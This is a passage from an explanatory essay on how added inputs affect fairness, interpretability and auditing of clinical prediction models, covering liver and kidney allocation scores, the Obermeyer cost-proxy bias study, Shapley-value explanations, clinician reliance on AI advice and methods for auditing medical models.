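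The evidence is better for access to transplants than for deaths. Plasencia found that transplant rates rose significantly for both sexes and ended slightly higher for women, but the rate at which candidates died or became too sick for a transplant did not change significantly. *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, by Kwong, Lake and colleagues, gives similar figures for adults in 2024. Men received 111.8 transplants per 100 patient-years of waiting and women received 108.8, while deaths before transplant were 12.4 for men and 15.0 for women.

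None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the formula, because the supply of livers grew at the same time. Kwong and colleagues report that livers from donors who died after their circulation stopped made up 28.1% of adult transplants in 2024, up from 16.7% in 2023. They link the increase to machines that keep donated livers working outside the body. With more livers available, hospitals pass over fewer candidates of either sex, which might narrow the gap under any formula.

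The blood tests don't capture some causes of the gap. Di Napoli and colleagues note that many women are too small for the average donor's liver, and that women less often get the extra points given for liver cancer, which is more common in men. MELD 3.0 gives women the same 1.33 points regardless of height. Plasencia found that transplant rates rose significantly in every height group except the shortest.

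The new input also needed a definition. Plasencia describes a new entry on the registration form, "Sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", which staff fill in together with the patient. For example, they select "female" for someone recorded as male at birth who takes feminising hormones, so an auditor cannot assume that the entry matches the birth record.

### Taking race out of kidney estimates

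The race term in the standard kidney equation resembles the second result. The equation relied on creatinine instead of a direct measurement of kidney function, and used race to partly make up for the missing measurement. This disadvantaged Black patients, because the race term gave them a higher estimate of kidney function for the same creatinine reading, which made them look healthier.

*Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls below 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. Someone whose estimate is too high starts later and stays behind in the queue. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease and found that they reached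 this threshold sooner when the estimate left out race. The researchers also found that the commonly used estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well. Removing race ended a systematic delay, but creatinine is still not a good measure of one person's kidney function.

In June 2022 the US transplant network required race-neutral estimates of kidney function for all new registrations. Transplant centres also had to adjust the waiting time of Black candidates already on the list. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports what happened to 274 eligible patients at one centre. By April 2024, 109 of them had received extra waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a maximum of 21. Another 104 got none because the centre lacked the laboratory records it needed. Some of the others had already received a transplant, and nine had died.

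The new formula was shorter, but correcting the old one's effects took more data. To restore a patient's waiting time, the centre needed old blood results showing when the patient would have crossed the threshold under the new formula. For 38% of the patients, it could not establish how much waiting time they had lost, even though everyone could read the old formula and knew what was wrong with it.

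Adding sex to the liver score helped women get transplants, while removing race from the kidney equation helped Black patients get onto the transplant list sooner. In both cases, group membership made up for a poor measurement. Whether this helped or harmed the group depended on the direction of the adjustment and on what the institution did with the result.

### More inputs cannot repair a wrong target

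*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that US health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The model used many inputs from insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but its developers had left out race. It predicted each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which the developers treated as a sign of how much care the patient would need.

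The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than White patients with the same score.

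The model predicted costs well for both groups. In the top 5% of predicted risk, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who compared predictions only with costs would have found almost nothing wrong. The bias arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to care, discrimination by doctors and less trust in them.

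A better data source would not have solved this problem. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $8,200 because she cannot get time off work to see a doctor. A model with perfect information would predict these costs exactly and rank her lower. Each input that improves the cost forecast brings the ranking closer to this unfair one. In the theorem's terms, $f$ itself is wrong, so a rule that improves efficiency is better only at finding expensive patients. Targets can also disadvantage groups not defined by race. Critics of the UK liver score argue that its target disadvantages younger patients.

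Obermeyer and colleagues tested the effect of the target by training new models in the same way, again without race, to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of scores when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model was worse at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first model's. In a separate simulation with the original scores, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic identification with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

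Doctors' reviews corrected very little of this. Doctors saw further information about patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If patients had been chosen at random within each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. If those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band had been chosen, it would have been 26.9%.

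The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and HealthExec reports that this reduced the bias by 84%. Even a target based on health can miss people, because a count of chronic conditions includes only those a doctor has diagnosed. A patient who rarely gets to see a doctor may look healthier than she is.

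## What added inputs do to the reasoning of clinicians and families

The doctors in Obermeyer's study could see more than the score, but they still corrected very little of its bias. To correct a recommendation, a doctor first has to understand it. This means predicting roughly what the model will recommend, seeing which facts about the patient drove the result, noticing when it is wrong, and weighing it against what they know about the patient.

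A doctor can do all of this at the bedside with the Child–Pugh score. The patient in the earlier example, with raised bilirubin and low albumin, scored seven, which is in the middle of three grades. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient has Gilbert's syndrome, a harmless inherited condition that raises bilirubin. Without the extra point for bilirubin, the score would be six, in the mildest grade.

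### Predicting the model's answer

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this step with members of the public, using New York apartments. In their first experiment, 1,250 people estimated selling prices, about 1,000 of them with help from a model. Some saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and others saw one with eight. Half were also shown the weight on each input. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for almost every apartment, so only the presentation differed. Before seeing each prediction, participants guessed what it would be. The table shows the average error in these guesses.

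| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight inputs | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the model's weights helped people a great deal when the model used two inputs. When it used eight, people who saw the weights did worse than people who didn't, even though they had everything they needed to calculate the answer. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, produced the same pattern.

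New concepts can slow people down more than added length does. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) wrote rules for choosing medicines or meals for imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They varied the number of lines from two to ten and the number of newly defined concepts from one to five. Longer rules added about 10 seconds to response times, and new concepts added about 20. Repeating a familiar term added a few seconds at most. People were also slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rule spelled it out in full.

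Neither length nor new concepts had a clear effect on accuracy. But Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also analysed only the 367 of 900 recruits who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. A doctor on a busy ward may not take the extra 20 seconds. If the result carries over to medicine, an input like QCOVID's deprivation score may be harder to follow than several more blood tests, because the reader first has to learn what it combines.

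The hardest task was judging whether the answer would change if one fact were different. People took longer and made more mistakes on it than on predicting the answer. Relatives ask this kind of question, such as whether a younger patient would have got the liver.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Since few people can trace dozens of inputs themselves, developers often supply a chart of the ones that mattered most for a particular patient. Many of these charts use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a team's reward among its players. In a decision model, the inputs are the players, and the reward is the difference between the patient's prediction and a starting prediction made without any inputs. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) gives the share of input $i$ as

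$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is how far the prediction moves from its starting point when the model has only the inputs in $S$. The last bracket is what $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The formula gives how far the prediction moves when $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time.

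The shares always add up to the whole change in the prediction. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), no other shares do this while also meeting two conditions: a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input adds more to every group.

These properties do not prevent misleading charts. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an unconscious patient would refuse ventilation. The estimate is 0.2 if no source reports an earlier refusal and 0.8 if at least one does, so further reports of the same refusal do not change it.

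If the hospital record and the family doctor's letter both report the refusal, they can be added to the model in two orders. Whichever report comes first moves the prediction by 0.6, and the other moves it by 0. Each comes first in half the orders, so each averages (0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3. If the patient's daughter also reports the refusal, each of the three reports comes first in a third of the orders and averages 0.2.

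| Sources reporting the refusal | Prediction | Share for each source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The same evidence looks weaker on the chart when more sources report it, because its effect is divided among them. Suppose that being over 80 adds 0.1 to the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. With ten reports of the refusal, age has the longest bar, even though the refusal moved the prediction six times as far. The daughter might conclude that the hospital is withholding ventilation because her father is old.

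*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that the explanation can depend on which inputs the developer counts as separate and which as redundant. Grouping all the reports together would give the refusal its full 0.6, but this is right only if they are copies, such as a letter that repeats the hospital's note. A conversation the daughter had with her father last month is new evidence. Someone has to know where each report came from to group them correctly.

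A doctor may also want to know whether a disputed letter made any difference. In the example it made none, because the prediction would still be 0.8 without it, yet the letter has a positive Shapley share. *MinShap* (2026) distinguishes how much an input contributes to a prediction from whether the other inputs already contain its information. A Shapley chart shows only the contribution.

Adding inputs makes it harder to calculate each input's share of a prediction, because an exact answer requires testing every possible group of inputs. Five inputs form 32 groups, 28 form about 268 million, and the 66 in Epic's sepsis model form more than 70 billion billion. Faster exact methods exist for some models, including those built from decision trees. For others, software usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

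Developers also have to decide what it means for an input to be absent. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that different ways of switching inputs off give the inputs different shares of the same prediction. For example, a developer could compare an 80-year-old with all adults or with other patients in intensive care. If most of the intensive care patients are also about 80, age will get a large share in the first comparison and almost none in the second.

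*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one, and concludes that these values should be expected to mislead decision-makers. The proof shows that such models exist, but not how often hospitals would encounter one. Duplicate inputs are the more immediate worry because medical records contain many of them.

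### Noticing a wrong prediction

In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a model's weights stayed closer to its mistaken price for an apartment than people who did not. The researchers had expected the weights to help people catch the model's mistakes. The invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. That weight was a strong clue to the mistake for anyone who could see it. The four groups' average estimates of the apartment's price ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million.

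The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. Two later experiments fit this explanation. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, there was no sign that visible weights made the mistake harder to correct. The effect also disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. For ordinary apartments, people with any version of the model were off by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. The model therefore helped with ordinary cases, but a hospital most needs someone to notice when a case is unusual.

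Clinicians have had similar trouble with explanations of medical images. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), each clinician worked through two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the prediction.

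| Help given | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Sound model | 75.9% |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heatmap | 64.0% |

The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians had lost, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not significant. To use such a heatmap, a clinician must realise that the highlighted bone is a sign of age and that the model should not be diagnosing pneumonia from it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that a heatmap shows which areas of an image were influential, but not what about them mattered.

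Language models can cite the guidelines and case reports behind an answer, which looks easier to check than other kinds of explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

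The citations helped doctors accept good advice, but they also led doctors to give up correct answers. When the doctor was wrong and the system right, doctors switched to the system's answer in 93 of 121 cases where they thought a source supported it, and in 17 of 50 where they thought none did. When the doctor was right and the system wrong, doctors kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the system's answer, and in 23 of 25 where they thought none did.

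Those last figures come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random, so some of the difference may reflect harder questions. The doctors also had good reason to trust the citations, because the system was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% when none did. That trust made the remaining errors more convincing. Having the doctors answer alone first did not prevent this, although answering alone first seemed to help in the apartment experiments. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout, and a stronger model would make fewer mistakes. GPT-5, using the same method, answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. But a lower error rate doesn't by itself make the remaining errors easier to catch.

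### Weighing advice against other knowledge

Doctors who consider a recommendation carefully can do worse than if they had copied it. In the dermatology study, doctors were right 82.6% of the time after considering the system's answers, while the published figures imply that the system alone was right about 87.5% of the time.

Nicolson and colleagues found the same thing with ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Without help, the clinicians were off by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the model's predictions reduced this to 15.7 days, and adding explanations, which compared parts of each image with images from the training data, reduced it to 14.3. The improvement from adding explanations was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with them than without, although confidence rose slightly overall. The model alone was off by 9.4 days.

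Neither test gave clinicians much chance to use what they would know about a real patient, because dermatology questions and single images contain little information that the model lacks. Sonographers also normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied harder decisions and got a very different result. Their model uses a patient's demographics, other illnesses, observations, medicines and earlier treatment to recommend a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. On the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the treatments doctors had chosen. Even with the additional data, this advantage disappeared in the cases where doctors most wanted help, which were patients with abnormal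 results in several organ systems and patients whose possible treatments varied widely.

The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice.

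| Advice | Physicians who chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by copying it, and significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians who got no advice could be due to chance. When the recommendation was poor, many used it as a starting point and chose a slightly different dose of fluid or drugs, which was often better. One wrote that the advice "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Some physicians who saw several options were frustrated by conflicting suggestions with similar predicted risks.

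Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let physicians give more attention to the patient. This is plausible, but only seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder. With advice, physicians were also much more likely to choose the exact treatment the model recommended (26.8% against 8.0% without it), and the increase was about as large when the recommendation was poor.

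None of these medical experiments varied only the number of inputs. The evidence that a longer model is itself harder to reason about comes mainly from experiments about apartments and fictional aliens. The medical studies provide better evidence about explanations, which hospitals rely on when a model is too long to follow directly.

### What people want at the bedside

Many people barely look at AI explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six ways of supporting users and found that questions from the AI contained the most information and probably overloaded users.

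Clinicians tend to like charts they can take in quickly. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff praised the colours and bars of Shapley charts, though one admitted not knowing what a Shapley value was. Participants wanted the charts to include normal ranges. Many also liked that the charts matched their clinical experience. This match is reassuring when the model is right, but a chart can list all the expected inputs and still accompany a wrong prediction.

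Ten clinicians in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) gave their highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, to a chart of the inputs that matter most across all patients, though such a chart doesn't explain any one patient's result. They gave 4.2 to statements of what would change a prediction, such as that cutting cholesterol by a certain amount would lower the risk by 15%, and one clinician valued these for counselling patients. But these statements describe how the model's output changes when one input changes, which doesn't prove that lowering a patient's cholesterol would have the same effect on their health.

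*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on members of the public and medical students. It found that the format often mattered more than the method used to calculate the explanation, and that participants preferred text to charts. An explanation in plain words could therefore win people's trust without being more accurate.

None of these experiments involved relatives deciding for a real patient. Research on such relatives suggests they need more than a better chart. *Surrogate Perspectives on the Communication and Support Processes* draws on 23 relatives of patients with long critical illnesses, and recommends that staff keep revisiting the care plan as the illness continues and involve families with compassion. Of the 21 relatives whose health literacy was scored, four had limited or marginal literacy.

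A prediction might help clinicians start conversations about serious illness. Family medicine residents in *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* said they felt unsure of their own forecasts and uneasy about raising serious illness with patients, and that an AI estimate could give them more confidence. Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues (2022) interviewed staff at a university hospital for *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation*. The staff described deciding under time pressure with too little knowledge of what patients wanted, and were open to support from AI. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* cites studies of pulmonary embolism in which explanations that named individual risk factors helped clinicians explain results to patients.

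A prediction that seems certain can also cut discussion short. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants worried about wrong answers that looked certain, and a consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor might not feel able to question one. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2023) argues that medical AI is more likely to damage than improve trust, empathy and communication between clinicians and patients. He is replying to the cardiologist Eric Topol, who expects AI to free doctors' time for their patients. To settle this disagreement, researchers would have to compare real conversations with and without a prediction, not just interview staff about their hopes and fears. They would also have to check whether relatives mentioned things about the patient that the model lacked.

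### When a summary is enough

Human judgment is hard to follow too. The ten clinicians who estimated fetal age each relied on about eight different features over the study, and these varied widely between clinicians. Families cannot inspect a consultant's thirty years of experience and usually accept a short explanation. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* argues that clinicians do not need to follow every step of a model's calculation, and that AI should meet the standard expected of human reasoning by explaining the key findings, the evidence and plausible alternatives.

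Many of the questions a clinician needs to ask about a tool don't involve tracing its inputs. *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends asking what decision the tool changes, whether its developers studied similar patients, what exactly it predicts, what happens when it is wrong, and who is then accountable. Checking the tool across many cases can answer some of these questions even if nobody understands its formula.

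This is a good reply to the demand that everyone follow every input, but only if the summary is good. The dermatology study shows that a wrong answer can persuade a doctor to give up a correct one when sources seem to support it. A useful summary therefore has to show the model's gaps as well as its reasons. For the patient whose refusal appears in ten places, it could state that all ten reports trace back to one conversation in 2021, and that the model has no information about what he has wanted since. His daughter could understand that in a few seconds, and she may know what he has wanted since then.

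## What added inputs do to an audit

The daughter needs to understand one result, but a full audit covers where the data came from, what the model computes, how it behaves on test cases, how its errors differ between patient groups, and what happened after people received its advice. Added inputs make each of these steps harder, and how much harder depends largely on whether the inputs interact.

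### Counting patient profiles

If every input is a yes-or-no fact, $n$ inputs allow $2^n$ different patient profiles. The table shows how thinly 10,000 past cases spread across them.

| Inputs | Possible profiles | Average past cases per profile |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10 |
| 28 | 268,435,456 | 0.00004 |

If a model uses three inputs, an auditor can look up every past patient with a given profile and see how they fared. The UK liver score uses 28, so almost every possible profile has no past patients to check. The average number of patients per profile is only a rough guide, because real patients cluster in some profiles and many inputs have more than two values.

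For an additive score, in which each input has a fixed weight, the number of possible profiles greatly overstates the difficulty of an audit. An auditor with the formula can check whether each of the 28 weights makes sense. Without the formula, 29 test patients are enough to find the weights. One has "no" for every input, and each of the others has "yes" for a different single input. The differences in score between the first patient and the others are the weights, which determine the score for all 268 million profiles. Past cases are also more useful for an additive score, because 10,000 of them provide more than 350 for each weight.

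This shortcut doesn't work when inputs interact. If every pair of the 28 inputs can interact, there are 378 more weights to check. If any combination can interact, the model may treat each profile differently. A test on one patient then guarantees nothing about a patient with a different profile, so an auditor would have to check every possible profile.

### Where the data came from

In the US, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to compatible patients in a fixed order, and it deteriorates while they search. If they expect the search to take too long, they can offer it out of sequence, passing over patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system to advise on this choice. It uses records of 143,821 kidneys to predict whether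 anyone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers.

An auditor who saw only the finished system would miss several decisions about those records. The offer records identify the donor but not which of the two kidneys a patient accepted. If a donor had only one early acceptance but both kidneys went to patients, the researchers counted both as accepted early. For 23% of donors, they had to infer outcomes from a single early acceptance. The refusal codes also changed in December 2021, so the researchers needed two lists of codes to remove refusals caused by practical problems, such as no surgeon being available.

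They also excluded 16,056 kidneys, a tenth of the total, whose donors' records showed an out-of-sequence offer, because they wanted to study how the normal order works. So the system learned nothing from the kidneys that coordinators had moved out of sequence, which are the closest precedents for its advice.

Data can also change after a model goes into use, for example when a laboratory switches test kits. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in mid-2023 in one input, a blood test for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Within 18 months, the shift would have changed the estimated risk of about 1% of patients by more than one percentage point. A similar shift in a more important input could have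 changed who got a nurse's help. Clalit detected the shift by monitoring the inputs themselves, and this monitoring has to cover every input added to a model.

### What the model computes

Pollack and colleagues wanted rules that a doctor could read. They fitted a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules, and compared them with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many trees and is too complicated to follow rule by rule.

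Keeping a kidney in the normal order was assigned a penalty of 1 if nobody accepts it within 100 offers, and moving it out of order unnecessarily was assigned a penalty of 0.5. If $p$ is the chance that someone accepts within 100 offers, the average penalty is $1-p$ for keeping the order and $0.5p$ for leaving it. Leaving the order is therefore better when $p$ is below two thirds.

Each readable model gives a range for $p$ and recommends an action only if the whole range is on one side of two thirds. For one group of kidneys, the tree's range was 0.918 to 0.939, so it recommended keeping the order. For another, the range was 0.486 to 0.710, and it made no recommendation. The system defers a kidney to a human reviewer if neither model makes a recommendation or if the two conflict. The table shows the results for 21,574 kidneys that the researchers set aside for testing.

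| Result from the readable models | Share of kidneys | Average cost, readable models | Average cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recommend the same action | 79.4% | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Only the tree makes a recommendation | 7.8% | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Only the rule set makes a recommendation | 6.4% | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 0.202 |

Readable rules decided 93.5% of the cases. Across all kidneys, the average cost was 0.143, 9.1% higher than XGBoost's 0.131. The study used XGBoost in place of human reviewers for the deferred kidneys, so it measures how many cases people would have to review but not how well they would decide them.

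About two thirds of the extra cost comes from kidneys for which only one readable model made a recommendation. An organisation could send these to reviewers too. If the reviewers did as well as XGBoost, the extra cost would fall to about 3%, but they would have to review 21% of all kidneys instead of 6.5%.

A prediction based only on the Kidney Donor Profile Index, a standard score of kidney quality, was right for 73.9% of kidneys. XGBoost, using the full set of donor information, was right for 81.5%. The readable system was right for 80.2%, so it kept most of the accuracy gained from the added inputs.

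It also makes checking much quicker, because reviewers can read 113 rules instead of 21,574 decisions. In a trial, an AI agent based on GPT-6 compared the rules with medical literature it had selected. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians, and considering the opposite action for eight. Physicians still need to check these recommendations.

One of the eight rules moves kidneys out of sequence if the donor's creatinine is very high, even when the quality score is good. Transplant centres have often turned such kidneys down, so the rule predicts their behaviour well. But recent studies suggest that this kind of kidney injury does not necessarily make a transplant fail sooner. The rule would have passed a test of accuracy alone. Other rules are easy to read but hard to interpret. One depends on whether the donor was shorter than 65 centimetres, which may matter only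 because it identifies babies.

### How the model behaves on test cases

Auditors can also test a model without understanding how it works internally. The simplest test is to change one input and keep the others fixed. This can show the daughter whether her father's age affected his result.

When inputs interact, an audit that changes one at a time covers very little. For a patient described by 28 yes-or-no inputs, it tests only 28 of the 268 million other possible profiles. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) calculates that with ten inputs measured on a scale, changing one at a time leaves more than 99.75% of the space of possible combinations unexplored. In an example with one disease and two tests from *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone had little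 effect on the estimated probability of disease, but raising both together increased it steeply.

Changing inputs separately can also create impossible patients, such as someone with failing kidneys and normal results on every related test. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, warn that shuffling inputs without restriction gives flawed measures of their importance, because it makes the model extrapolate beyond the cases it learned from.

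Another test is to remove a whole source and measure accuracy again. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on Decision2Care, an AI system that chooses which of an emergency patient's examinations and tests to look at and then makes a diagnosis. The system was right in 86.5% of 546 recorded admissions. Removing the CT scan reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 points among patients who had them, while removing routine blood tests changed it by 1.3 points or less. Removing two pancreatic enzyme tests lowered accuracy by 9.9 points among everyone who had them, but by 54.1 points among those with pancreatitis. An average over all patients can make a source look much less important than it is for some of them.

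This test can mislead when sources overlap, because removing one changes nothing if another contains the same information. In a study of liver scarring, *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis* (2026), removing either the platelet count or a standard score calculated partly from it did not reduce one model's accuracy. Removing related inputs together solves this problem, but the auditor has to work out which inputs are related. In *The C-index illusion* (2026), which uses hard-drive sensors, removing any single input made little difference, but removing three measures of age and use together cut the model's C-statistic from 0.96 to 0.87.

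Information can also remain after an auditor removes the input that supplied it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that a model trained without timestamps could still predict the time of day from the other inputs with 85% accuracy. A hospital that deletes race from its data therefore can't assume that the model is unable to infer it.

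Auditors can test their methods on simulated populations, because they know which problems they built in. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) created artificial patients for 16 medical prediction tasks. They tested a method for finding out whether a gap between groups came from inputs that stood in for social disadvantage or from errors in the recorded outcomes. The method was right in all 144 controlled cases. But when they gave it the wrong list of stand-in inputs, it missed all 48 cases in which such inputs had caused the gap, and it gave no warning.

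When an audit finds no gap, there may be none, the auditor may have checked the wrong inputs, or the group may have been too small to show one. Adding inputs gives the auditor more chances to check the wrong ones. Simulations contain only the problems that their designers thought to include, so they cannot replace tests on real patients.

### How errors fall across groups

A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk go on to have the outcome. An auditor can check this for each group, but results from small groups are unreliable. Dividing 10,000 patients by sex, five ethnic groups and four age bands produces 40 groups with an average of 250 patients. If 2.3% of patients have the outcome, that is about six per group on average, and if the model misses one more of those six, the group's miss rate rises by 17 points.

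Good calibration can also hide harm to patients who have no data from a newly added source. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) simulated adding laboratory results to a model that predicts, three hours after arrival, which emergency patients will need admission. Some patients have no results by then. The study compared the updated model with one retrained on the old inputs, using 78,475 visits to one US hospital and 100,000 to another. Each model flagged the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk. The table shows what share of admitted patients without laboratory results each model flagged.

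| | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Second hospital | 22.6% | 4.9% |

The updated model flagged more admitted patients overall and had better measured calibration, but it flagged far fewer of the untested patients who needed admission. Doctors tend to order tests for patients who worry them, so having no results is a sign of lower risk. A model can give untested patients the right average risk and still rank almost none of them high enough to be flagged.

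Adding a source can change how two patients rank against each other even when neither has data from it. Suppose a score gives three points for a fast heart rate and two for being over 75. A new blood test contains much of the same information as heart rate, so when the developers refit the score, the heart-rate weight falls to one. An untested patient with a fast heart rate used to rank above an untested 80-year-old with a normal one, and now ranks below, although nobody has learned anything new about either patient. This can happen in a purely additive score because each weight depends on which other inputs the developers included.

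Siddappa and colleagues found the loss of alerts in every group they checked by race, age, sex and type of insurance. An auditor who looked only for gaps between those groups could miss it. The auditor would need to compare patients who have the new data with patients who don't. Using separate alert thresholds for these two groups recovered most or all of the lost alerts with almost no downside. The study used past records and measured missed alerts, so it is unclear how many patients would have been harmed. Doctors might have noticed some of the missed cases anyway.

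The results of an audit at one hospital may not apply to another. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about the same patients, and *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) measures how vulnerable a group is to such disagreement. This measure ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at each one.

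### What happened after the advice

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that an audit of Epic's sepsis model should track the model's usefulness over time and compare wards, hospitals and ways of working, because recalculating its accuracy is not enough.

At each step, Decision2Care logs the question, the information available and the probability of every option. For one patient with abdominal pain, the logged probability of a blood clot in the lung was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. An auditor can remove a result and run the step again. In four cases, the system was confident but wrong, and Bao and colleagues traced each error to a single imaging report. Without those reports, the system got three of the four cases right.

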